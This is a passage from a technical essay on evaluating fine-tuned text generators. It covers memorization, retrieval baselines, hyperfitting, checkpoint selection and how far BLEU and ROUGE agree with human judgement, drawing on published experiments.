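In the remaining case, the reference was "prepare release HikariCP - 1.3.8" and the model wrote the same thing with 1.3.9. The training set contained the pattern with other version numbers, and the model had filled in a wrong one. If each number and punctuation mark counts as a token, eight of the nine tokens match in one unbroken run. Ignoring capitals, BLEU is

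$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.86$$

A developer who trusted this message would record the wrong release. The raters still preferred it to NNGen's vaguer "prepare for next development iteration".

Retrieval doesn't beat every neural model. Pavel and Rebedea, who argue that Liu and colleagues compared NNGen with a weak one, trained separate networks for different file types. As a group, these networks outscored NNGen on the original data, but on the cleaned data they did so only after the researchers replaced the names of variables, functions and classes in Java code with placeholders. Their improved single network still couldn't beat NNGen, and Etemadi and Monperrus cite a later study in which NNGen also outperformed more advanced neural methods. We can't tell from the stronger models'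 BLEU scores whether they write new messages or choose better old ones.

#### A hundred examples from the right project

Etemadi and Monperrus traced where NNGen's messages came from. For 60% of the test commits, the nearest neighbour was in the same software project. They then kept only projects with more than 50 training commits and limited where the program could search:

| Where the program searches | BLEU |
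|---|---|
| All projects | 17.06 |
| Same project only | 17.64 |
| Other projects only | 2.68 |

The median project had only about 100 training commits, so a hundred examples from the same developers helped the program more than thousands from other people. Adding those thousands lowered the score slightly. Of the experiments on reused training text, this one is closest to fine-tuning on a small dataset from one or two writers. But these projects were popular and probably had settled conventions for commit messages. Etemadi and Monperrus warn that the method may fail in projects that are new or lack such conventions.

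### Image captions

Image captions allow a cleaner comparison, because people rated the borrowed and generated captions against the same human captions. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) used the MSCOCO dataset, which has 82,783 training images with five captions each. For a new image, the program finds the 90 most similar training images and pools their 450 captions. It then returns the caption that overlaps most with the others in the pool, ignoring outliers.

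With this selection step, the program gets a BLEU of 26.0, compared with 11.2 for a random caption from the single most similar image. A caption that resembles many captions of similar pictures will probably also resemble the references, so the program is in effect choosing text to suit the metric.

In a companion paper, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, compared this program with three neural systems. One is a recurrent network that writes a caption directly from the image. Another first detects words that are likely to fit the image, arranges them into candidate sentences, and uses a separate component to check how well each candidate fits the image. The third system combines the two. Human judges saw each system's caption beside a human one, without knowing which was which, for 1,000 images:

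| System | BLEU | Judged at least as good as the human caption | Captions that occur in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 26.0 | 27.6% | 100% |
| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 29.0% | 60.3% |
| Word detection | 25.7 | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combined | 27.3 | 34.2% | 61.3% |

The nearest-neighbour program scored slightly higher on BLEU than the word-detection system, but the judges rated it clearly worse. The recurrent network repeated a training caption word for word 60% of the time. Some repetition is natural when thousands of people describe similar photographs in one sentence, but only 4.8% of human captions were repeats.

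Devlin and colleagues suspect that the lack of new captions partly explains why judges liked the recurrent network less than the word-detection system. This is doubtful, because the combined system repeated training captions just as often as the recurrent network, and judges rated it as highly as word detection. Both of the better-rated systems include the component that checks captions against the image, so people may care more about whether a caption fits the image than whether it is new.

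On the official test set, with five references per image, human captions scored 21.7 on BLEU, while a version of the nearest-neighbour program scored 27.9. The human captions scored higher on METEOR, which gives some credit for synonyms, with 25.2 against 23.7.

The average BLEU also hides where borrowing works. Devlin and colleagues sorted the test images by how closely they resembled training images:

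| System | BLEU, least familiar fifth | BLEU, most familiar fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 18.4 | 33.2 |
| Recurrent network | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Word detection | 20.9 | 29.9 |

The ranking on familiar images reverses completely on unfamiliar ones, with the nearest-neighbour program falling from first to last. So many test images look familiar partly because the dataset's builders chose every image to fit one of 80 categories. A developer whose users will send unfamiliar inputs would pick the wrong system by relying on the overall score.

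### Text from brain recordings

A model could score well even if its input contained no information. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested this on models designed to reconstruct what a person is reading from EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. They fine-tuned BART on 10,710 recordings of people reading sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia, then trained it again with random numbers in place of the recordings.

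Earlier studies had evaluated such models with teacher forcing, a technique meant for training. The model predicts one word at a time, and after each prediction the evaluation program supplies the correct word before asking for the next one. A wrong guess therefore can't lead the model astray. Jo and colleagues scored BART both with this help and without it (BLEU-1 counts only single words):

| Trained and tested on | BLEU-1, correct words supplied | BLEU-1, no help | BLEU-4, correct words supplied | BLEU-4, no help |
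|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Random noise | 39.7 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 0.4 |

Noise did as well as brain signals in both conditions. Pegasus and T5, two other pretrained models, gave much the same result.

About 26 of the 39 BLEU-1 points come from giving the model the correct preceding words, and have nothing to do with memorization. After "not a particularly", for example, it is easy to guess that an adjective follows. For the reference "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one," BART with this help produced a broken string that happened to include "good", "but", "is it" and "one" in the right places, and it produced exactly the same string from noise.

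The other 14 points come from fluent text unrelated to the input. Without help, BART produced a sentence for the same film review about a man elected to the House of Representatives in 1946. The version trained on noise produced one about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Both began with "He was", as the models' outputs often did. Such sentences share words like "a" and "the" with almost any reference, which gives them some BLEU-1 score but almost no BLEU-4.

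Jo and colleagues suggest that the models may be memorizing patterns from the training text. The models can't have memorized the test sentences, because the researchers split the data so that no sentence occurred in more than one set. BART could have picked up "He was" from the Wikipedia sentences during fine-tuning, or from its pretraining. The choice of pretrained model does affect the score. On noise alone, T5 had a BLEU-1 of 15.5 and Pegasus only 9.1, although both were fine-tuned on the same sentences. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to compare the outputs with the fine-tuning sentences or fine-tune the same pretrained model on different text.

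T5 may have learned a little from the recordings. After training on EEG, it got a BLEU-1 of 16.6 on EEG and 15.4 on noise, and a second combination of datasets showed a similar gap. But noise also differs from the EEG used in training, which could lower the score by itself.

#### A new dataset in 2026

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the noise test with eight models, including newer ones designed for EEG. On the same reading dataset, the scores for real recordings and noise were again indistinguishable. Without help, EEGPT, one of the newer models, had a BLEU-1 of 16.3 on EEG and 16.0 on noise.

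They blame the data, because EEG signals change from day to day even when the same person thinks of the same sentence. In their new dataset, COFETT, two participants silently recalled sentences over eight days, repeating each one 4 or 16 times. They also replaced BLEU with an embedding metric, the correlation between a vector computed from the EEG and a vector for the sentence. On this measure, EEGPT scored 17.1% on brain signals and 6.5% on noise, and the other seven models showed similar gaps.

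This is some evidence that EEG carries information about language, but not that the models can turn it into text. BLEU on COFETT was still barely higher for EEG than for noise (16.2 against 16.0 for EEGPT). The test and training recordings came from different sessions, but the participants were recalling the same sentences, so a model only had to recognise a sentence from training. When Zhang and colleagues added training sentences that weren't in the test set, the results didn't improve.

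The noise control also needs checking, because all eight models have the same noise scores on COFETT as on the older data, to two decimal places. This suggests that both sets of scores come from the same noise runs. If so, the control can't show how well a model would score on COFETT by ignoring the signal and learning what the dataset's repeated sentences have in common.

### What carries over to smaller datasets?

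All of these training sets are larger than a typical small fine-tuning set, and some of the results depend on their size. The caption program scored much worse when it pooled captions from fewer than 20 neighbouring images. With only a few hundred training images, the twentieth neighbour would often show something quite different from the image being captioned.

ELI5's overlap also depends on the size of the training set. The crowdworkers marked 39.5% of the pairs as paraphrases, or about 2.8 of the seven training questions paired with each validation question. If a developer kept a random 1% of the training set, or about 2,700 questions, each paraphrase would have a 1% chance of being kept, so fewer than 3% of the validation questions would still have one.

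However, a small dataset is rarely a random sample of a huge one. The commit messages show that about a hundred examples can be enough when they come from the same project as the test examples. Random splitting also tends to put near-duplicates of test examples into the training set. If a library's test question about opening hours has one near-duplicate and the developer uses 80% of the data for training, the duplicate has about an 80% chance of being in the training set, whether the dataset has 300 questions or 300,000. With two near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set is about 96%.

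The noise test works on datasets of any size but may be most useful on small ones. A model needs many examples to learn how outputs depend on inputs, but far fewer to learn the usual opening and length of an answer. After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, a larger part of its score could therefore come from text that would suit almost any input.

### Models trained on the test answers

Memorization raises scores most when the training set contains the test answers themselves. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, did this deliberately with HELM-lite, a collection of ten public tests. They trained small versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, all with fewer than 250 million parameters, on the test sets of nine tests and left out the tenth. Two of the tests score free text by its overlap with a reference:

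| Test | Best model on the leaderboard, May 2025 | BART, test answers in training | BART, this test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 26.2 | 66–92 | 0.2–2.7 |
| Questions about stories (F1) | 80.4 | 82–99.5 | 0–0.7 |

The smallest BART has 23 million parameters and trained for up to 100 epochs. Its BLEU on translation was about 90, more than three times that of the best large model, but fell to 1.0 when the translation test was left out of the training data. Hasan and colleagues call this a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Memorized text scores very low when the test references don't resemble it, as shown by the last column and by the similar score of 2.68 for commit messages from other projects.

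Two of Hasan and colleagues' results don't fit their conclusion that their models fail on any test they weren't trained on. HELM-lite includes two versions of the Natural Questions test, one with supporting passages and one without, and they probably share many questions and answers. When Hasan and colleagues omitted the version without passages from training, the smallest BART was still trained on the other one. It scored 73.5 on the omitted version, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 50.2.

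## Does heavy overfitting make generated text worse?

Copying and overfitting don't always occur together. The zero-shot MilaNLP version pasted every knowledge sentence into its replies without having overfitted, and an overfitted model can copy little. Knowing that a model does either isn't enough to judge the quality of its text. Ziegler and colleagues' raters preferred copied summaries to human ones, and in a 2024 experiment people preferred the output of models trained far past the point where developers normally stop.

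### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained language models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, for 20 epochs. In this procedure, which they call hyperfitting, they kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) very low to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining, and trained until the loss on the passages was close to zero.

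They then took 300 texts from Wikipedia, BBC News and a fiction collection, gave each model the first 32 tokens and had it generate the next 224. Freelance raters compared each continuation with the original and chose the better one or called them equal, with three ratings per pair. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Pretrained models tend to repeat themselves under this method. For example, TinyLlama, the smallest model, repeated "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" until it reached the length limit.

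The usual remedy for loops is sampling, which picks the next token at random from the more probable ones. These are the percentages of continuations that raters judged at least as good as the original:

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy | Hyperfitted, training text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 | 44.1 |
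| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4 | – | 52.4 | – |

Much of the improvement from hyperfitting comes from avoiding loops, which sampling also does. Hyperfitting improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama by only 4.4 points over sampling, and gave it no advantage when the models wrote just 96 tokens (50.1% against 50.5%). Still, these results don't suggest that overfitting ruined the text.

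The hyperfitted models didn't get these ratings by reciting their training data. Of a further 1,000 texts from each model, fewer than 2% shared more than 10 consecutive tokens with the 2,000 training passages. The longest match Carlsson and colleagues report is 40 tokens, from DeepSeek. For the last column of the table, a program stopped the model from continuing a training passage whenever the model's five most recent tokens occurred in the training set. The ratings of the two larger models tested this way fell by less than two points.

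Short matches became more common, mainly when the new text resembled the training text. The share of Llama 8B's continuations with a match of more than five tokens rose from 38% to 85% on fiction and from 8% to 29% on news, but stayed at 4% on Wikipedia. Five or six tokens is only a phrase. However, the test inputs in most small fine-tuning projects resemble the training inputs, so the fiction figure is the most relevant.

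### Why perplexity rises

Held-out loss tells a very different story from the raters. Researchers often report it as perplexity. For a text of T tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Before hyperfitting, Llama 8B had a perplexity of 13.1 on the 300 human-written texts, which means it gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 1/13. After hyperfitting, its perplexity on the same texts rose to 103.

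One of the news texts, which contains the words "Manchester City", shows how this can happen without damaging the output. After "Manchester", the original Llama gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. The hyperfitted version gave "United" 92.8% and "City" 2.0%. The perplexity for the word "City", which is the reciprocal of its probability, rises from about 5 to 50. But both versions would write "United" with greedy decoding, so the increase doesn't change the generated text.

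Neither "Manchester" nor "United" occurs in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned to associate them during pretraining. Hyperfitting strengthened that association. Across all 300 texts, the average probability of the top-ranked token rose from 48% to 74%.

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trace this kind of overconfidence to the training loss. A model computes a score $z_j$ for every possible next token j and converts the scores to probabilities $p_j$. If y is the token in the training text, the gradient of the loss is

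$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each training step raises the score of y and lowers every other score, including those of words that would have fit just as well. The next pass over the data repeats the same sentence with the same single continuation, so the scores of those alternatives fall a little further. Held-out text often uses one of those alternatives, so its perplexity rises.

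### What changes in the model?

Sharper predictions explain the high perplexity but not why the text improves. If training only exaggerated the differences between token scores, their order would stay the same, so greedy decoding would pick the same tokens and produce the same repetitive loops as before.

In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with TinyLlama. They hyperfitted it for 260 epochs, then sharpened the original model's predictions until they were, on average, as certain as the hyperfitted version's. The sharpened original still repeated itself. Distinct tokens made up 39.7% of its text, compared with 40.0% without sharpening and 68.4% for the hyperfitted version.

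So the ranking of the tokens must have changed. Li and colleagues looked at 256 tokens chosen by the hyperfitted model. The original model had ranked 61% of them first, 26% between second and tenth, and 13% lower, including some below 200th.

Fine-tuning seems to make the model favor certain words depending on context, rather than everywhere. To test this, researchers took the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank and added their average increase in score to the original model's scores. Repetition got worse, even when they added only 1% of the increase. Most of the change in the model's internal representations occurs in its last layer, but training only the last five layers with LoRA, a tuning method that needs less compute, raised the share of distinct tokens only to 46.9%.

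The effect doesn't appear in every model, either. Full hyperfitting of Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered the rate of repeated token pairs only from 66% to 65%.

It is still unclear why overfitting makes a model rank better tokens first. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to very low loss teaches a model to rank an acceptable token first, whatever the text is about. Two of their results fit this. Models trained on the same passages in a different order disagreed about the top token roughly 30% of the time, so the passages alone don't determine what a model will write. Even 16 passages were enough for TinyLlama to produce text in which more than half the tokens were distinct.

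### Does this apply to tasks with expected answers?

These results concern open-ended continuation, where a story can go on in many acceptable ways. Carlsson and colleagues didn't score the continuations against the originals with BLEU or ROUGE, and those scores would have meant little. But a visitor who asks when the library opens needs one particular time. A hyperfitted model might put 90% of its probability on "ten" because another branch opens then, and that answer would be wrong even if the model avoided repetition. Hyperfitting is also less useful for 15-word answers, because they leave little room for loops.

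The raters chose the continuation they preferred, so their choices don't measure factual accuracy. In one published sample, both models smoothly continue a Wikipedia passage about the Twelfth Amendment to the US constitution, but both make factual errors. The hyperfitted Llama dates the amendment's ratification to 1805, a year late, and wrongly writes that it corrected the "three-fifths rule", which was about counting enslaved people. The original Llama gets the date and purpose right, but writes that the politician John Breckinridge served in the War of 1812, which began six years after his death.

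The effect of hyperfitting on benchmarks with fixed answers varied widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 8B fell from 65.4% to 58.9% after hyperfitting, and DeepSeek from 46.4% to 44.5%. In a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Llama's accuracy dropped from 84.7% to 39.3% without examples in the prompt, but stayed at about 90% with them. The model could evidently still judge a review but needed examples to answer in the expected form. Carlsson and colleagues describe the effect on most such tests as very small, which understates the drops in the results without examples.

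### Over-memorization in maths and science

Ruan and colleagues studied tasks that do have a right answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices added to them. Perplexity on the reference solutions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was several times higher after epoch 10 than after epoch 3. Accuracy was not lower. They call this state over-memorization, and they looked for costs that accuracy on the usual test would miss:

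| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Same questions with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of n-grams in the answers | 47.7 | 37.7 |

The opening sentences were remarks such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." These accuracy losses are real but modest, and one benchmark accounts for nearly half of the gap on unfamiliar questions. The change in calibration may matter more in practice. After epoch 10, the model gave most of its answers with more than 90% confidence, so users could no longer rely on its confidence to spot doubtful answers.

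In maths, a model can have high perplexity on the reference solution and still reach the right number, because a problem usually has several valid solutions and the reference shows only one. In free-text tasks, the wording is the answer, so high perplexity is more likely to come with worse output.

The same pattern appears with much less data. Ruan and colleagues trained on 300 questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and used the rest for evaluation. Between epochs 2 and 10, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. With only about 150 test questions, the rise in accuracy could be due to chance, but there is no sign that accuracy collapsed.

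Overfitting can reduce variety even though hyperfitted models use a richer vocabulary, because the two groups mostly measured different things. Carlsson and colleagues counted repetition within a text and compared texts written from different openings. Ruan and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question, and found that the extra attempts helped the epoch-10 model less because they were too alike. A very confident model can write one text that doesn't repeat itself, then write nearly the same text when asked again.

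### Which tasks and tuning methods lead to most memorization?

A model's task affects how much of its training data it gives away. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5 on five tasks. They then gave each model the beginnings of training inputs and used a plagiarism detector to check whether it produced text resembling the remainder of any of them, including paraphrases:

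| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Answering patients' questions | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% |

One explanation for why summarization models memorize more than sentiment models is that a summary draws on the whole input, so the model has to retain more of it, while a few words are enough to tell whether a review is positive. A sentiment model also normally outputs a single label, so it has little opportunity to repeat text.

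The news figure may overstate memorization. Each input in that dataset joins several articles about the same event, so a model that copied the first part could produce something close to the second. That would explain the 14% found before any fine-tuning. For all five tasks, Zeng and colleagues looked for leaked inputs. They did not measure the reuse of training answers, which is what raises a model's BLEU or ROUGE.

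The tuning method made a larger difference in Wang and Li's *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025). They trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers for 10 epochs, generated 1,000 texts with each model and ran the same kind of plagiarism detector on them. Updating all the weights led to the highest ROUGE-L scores but also the most memorization. With 20 copies of each paper in the training set, more than half of the texts paraphrased a training document. LoRA produced almost no detectable plagiarism, and its ROUGE-L scores were only slightly lower.

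Wang and Li didn't check whether the higher scores came from the reused passages, so these results suggest but don't show that memorization increases overlap. The results on their second dataset, of patients' questions and doctors' replies, suggest otherwise. After training on 10,000 of these, the fully tuned GPT-2 produced texts much closer to its training data, with a median similarity of around 0.7, but its ROUGE-L rose only from 0.081 to 0.084 and its BLEU fell from 0.008 to 0.006. Doctors' replies vary widely between patients, so a memorized reply is unlikely to match the reference reply to a different patient.

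LoRA's advantage may also be partly due to settings. Wang and Li report a single learning rate for all methods, 200 times the one used for hyperfitting. That rate is ordinary for LoRA but very high for full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, and in Ruan and colleagues' experiments a higher rate brought on over-memorization sooner. The over-memorized maths model in those experiments was trained with LoRA. Tests designed to tell training examples from new ones worked noticeably better on it after epoch 10 than after epoch 3, so LoRA reduces memorization but doesn't prevent it.

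### Vague replies in counterspeech

Overfitting could also do harm that a search for copied passages would miss. *Machines Against Rage* (Bonaldi, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the shared-task report, describes fine-tuned counterspeech models that give catch-all replies such as "they are our brothers and sisters". The problem was worst with decoding methods that look for the most probable text. These methods scored well on overlap metrics even though their replies were repetitive and unspecific.

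Bonaldi suspects that fine-tuning on hateful messages teaches the model to rely too much on a few words, a problem called lexical overfitting. For example, a message containing "migrants" would get a reply that suits any message about migrants. In 200 rated replies from an earlier experiment, she found that replies tended to be more specific when the model spread its attention more evenly (a correlation of 0.42). Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction.

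To test the idea, she added a penalty during training that spread the model's attention more widely, and tried a second one that directed it to chosen words. Human raters scored the replies for specificity from 1 to 5. When the hateful messages were about groups that also appeared in training, neither penalty helped much. The largest gain was from 2.60 to 2.62, and with another decoding method both penalties lowered the score. For groups left out of training, scores rose by between 0.03 and 0.19 points. These results only weakly support overfitting as the main cause. The most probable reply to a hateful message may be a bland one even for a model that hasn't overfitted.

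The further a left-out group's references were from the training replies about the most similar group, the lower the model's overlap scores were, with an average correlation of −0.89. There were only five groups, but the result fits those for borrowed captions and commit messages.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training, and a developer who trains for many epochs has to pick one. Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing with LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant of it:

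| Method | Chosen by | Epoch | Accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Accuracy, unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| LoRA | highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| PiSSA | lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA | highest validation accuracy | 10 | 51.4% | 65.5% |

The last column is higher than the earlier 60.2% and 58.1%, apparently because it leaves out the hardest benchmark. Selecting by perplexity gives a much earlier checkpoint. With LoRA, this lowers accuracy by 1.3 points on familiar questions and raises it by 2.7 on unfamiliar ones. With PiSSA, it lowers accuracy on familiar questions by 2.9 points without raising it on unfamiliar ones.

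Preference also tends to peak after perplexity has reached its lowest point. Ruan and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 general instructions and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a standard model, correcting for length. Perplexity was lowest after the first epoch, when the model won 5.9% of comparisons. After epoch 6, perplexity had more than doubled, but the model won 11.6%. The human raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also preferred models trained well beyond the lowest validation loss.

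#### ROUGE over 300 epochs

What ROUGE selects depends on how long the developer keeps watching. Benzoni, Langhals and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning and abstractive summarisation for radiological reports*, trained PEGASUS, a summarisation model, to turn the findings of a chest X-ray report into a short conclusion. Half the conclusions had six tokens or fewer, and more than 60% said in some form that nothing was wrong. They tracked ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore on the validation set at every epoch. For the version of PEGASUS already trained to write one-line summaries, with all of the roughly 2,700 training examples, the scores rose, collapsed and recovered:

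| Stage | Epoch | ROUGE-1 | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 6 | 0.46 | "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality." or nothing at all |
| Collapse | around 23 | far lower | the same line, or "Nurse Nurse…" |
| Highest score | 257 | 0.63 | also real findings, such as "Small left pleural effusion." |

Developers often use early stopping, which ends training once the validation score has not improved for a few epochs. Here it would have kept the model from epoch 6, whose ROUGE-1 of 0.46 came largely from one stock sentence. BERTScore would not have revealed the problem, because it also peaked at epoch 6, at 0.80. Benzoni and colleagues found it by reading the outputs and sorting them into normal and abnormal. Their figures imply that the epoch-6 model got about 61% of cases right, slightly fewer than a program that always answers "normal". The epoch-200 model got about 71% right,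 so it had learned something about the reports.

With only 268 examples, the same model peaked at epoch 52 with a ROUGE-1 of 0.47, then declined and didn't recover. Training may have ended too soon for it to recover. With all the data, the recovery began after 32 epochs, or about 86,000 examples counting repeats, while 300 epochs over 268 examples come to about 80,000. Benzoni and colleagues also guess that the small run would have needed more than 330 epochs to recover, but they didn't test this.

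The effect of longer training varies, though. In the counterspeech task, one team's Mistral model scored higher after 300 steps than after 500. Another PEGASUS model's scores rose steadily without collapsing, but a larger version never learned the task properly and wrote lines such as "Everton defenders are grossly clear of left lung effusion."

#### What a developer can do

None of these studies tracked validation loss, an overlap metric and human preference through the same training run. Benzoni and colleagues report neither validation loss nor clinicians' ratings, and raters in the hyperfitting study compared only the start of training with the end. The evidence suggests that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually comes early in training, and that it is the cautious choice if users will ask about things the training set doesn't cover. The checkpoint with the highest ROUGE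 may have only one good stock answer, or it may be a much later one that can do the task. To tell which, a developer can score the most common training answer as a baseline and count how many different outputs each checkpoint produces. People who know the subject could then compare a few checkpoints blind, which would show whether the later ones are worth using.

Ruan and colleagues recommend stopping after one to four epochs, or taking the most accurate checkpoint whose perplexity is within a set range. They also averaged the weights of the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. Without further training, the merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six unfamiliar benchmarks, better than either original checkpoint.

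## How far do these metrics agree with human judgement?

Readers of the ELI5 answers preferred human text that ROUGE-L had scored lower, and the counterspeech judge ranked twelve entries above the one with the highest overlap scores. Yet BLEU became the standard in translation because it seemed to agree closely with human judgement. Both results can be right, because a metric's agreement with people depends on which outputs researchers compare.

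### Ways to measure agreement

To test a metric, researchers usually have people rate the outputs of several systems on the same task, then calculate how strongly those ratings correlate with the metric's scores. Much of this data comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) analysed WMT's 2019 ratings, in which people typically gave each system 1,500 to 2,500 scores between 0 and 100.

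If system i has an average human rating $h_i$ and a metric score $m_i$, the usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between metric scores and human scores is 1 if the systems lie on a rising straight line when one score is plotted against the other, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if there is no linear relation.

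System-level agreement with human judgement shows whether a metric can rank systems by their average scores. It doesn't show whether the metric can pick the better of two outputs for the same input, which is usually harder because a single score is noisy. A developer who uses BLEU to choose among candidate answers needs agreement on individual outputs, which BLEU's designers never promised.

Pairwise accuracy is simpler than a correlation. It is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. Its weakness is that it counts a pair people can barely tell apart as much as a pair with an obvious winner. WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which takes certainty into account. For each pair, a statistical test produces a p-value, which is low when there is strong evidence that the first system is better and near 1 when the evidence favours the second. The test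 runs once on the human ratings and once on the metric's scores, and the metric's credit for the pair is

$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

If the human ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.50, which favours neither item, the metric scores 0.52 for that pair. The final score is the average over all pairs.

### Comparing fine-tuned systems with prompted ones

Suppose a developer fine-tunes three models on a small dataset, writes prompts for three others, and has people rate all six. These are invented numbers:

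| System | BLEU (× 100) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned A | 30 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned B | 34 | 55 |
| Fine-tuned C | 38 | 60 |
| Prompted D | 4 | 70 |
| Prompted E | 6 | 75 |
| Prompted F | 8 | 80 |

BLEU has a correlation of 1 with human judgement among the fine-tuned models and also among the prompted ones, so a study that tested it only on fine-tuned models would have found no problem. But across all six models, the correlation is −0.85, and BLEU orders only 6 of the 15 pairs correctly. Fine-tuning has taught A, B and C the wording of the references, which adds nearly 30 points to their BLEU scores whether or not their answers are good.

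Adding a seventh, broken system with a BLEU of 0 and a human rating of 5 raises the correlation from −0.85 to 0.10 and pairwise accuracy from 40% to 57%. BLEU is still just as misleading about the other six systems.

Mathur and colleagues propose a way to find such outliers from the human ratings. It uses the median, because a broken system distorts the mean:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\,|h_i - \text{median}(h)|, \qquad z_i = \frac{h_i - \text{median}(h)}{\text{MAD}}$$

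They drop any system whose z is more than 2.5 from zero. In the example, the median rating is 60 and the median distance from it is 10, so MAD is 14.83. The broken system has a z of −3.7 and drops out, which brings the correlation back to −0.85. (The procedure can't repair the deeper problem, since none of the remaining six is an outlier.)

Something similar may have happened in translation. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but Reiter's 2018 review found that its correlation with human ratings for English and German changed every year between 2006 and 2016. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the correlation was low until 2012 because strong rule-based systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores, were still competing against statistical systems that learned from human translations. As the rule-based entries became fewer and weaker, the mismatch between their quality and their scores would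 have lowered the correlation less.

### How much do outliers matter in translation?

In the 2019 WMT data, most correlations look excellent until the outliers go. YiSi-1 in this table is an embedding metric that works much like BERTScore:

| Language pair | Systems | Outliers | BLEU, all | BLEU, without outliers | YiSi-1, all | YiSi-1, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
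| English to Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Lithuanian to English | 11 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The metrics overrated the bad system in the Gujarati data, so removing it makes them look better. Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers. The choice of software also matters. For English to German, the correlation for a second implementation of BLEU fell from 0.92 to 0.42 on the same systems. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with its source instead of a reference, had the largest drop. Its correlation for English to German was 0.92 with the outliers and −0.01 without them.

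Critics of BLEU have sometimes relied on equally unreliable numbers. The WMT organisers had reported that correlations with human judgement drop, sometimes below zero, when only the best systems are compared. Mathur and colleagues show that correlations over four systems are mostly noise. In the German-to-English data, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

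*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) shows how the spread in translation quality affects the metrics' agreement with experts on single texts. The study used translations from Galen, the ancient Greek physician. BLEU's correlation with expert ratings was −0.08 on one text and 0.42 on another, where quality varied widely. On the second text, BERTScore's correlation was 0.85. The paper concludes that these metrics can detect catastrophically bad translations but can't separate the good ones.

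#### How large a BLEU gain is real?

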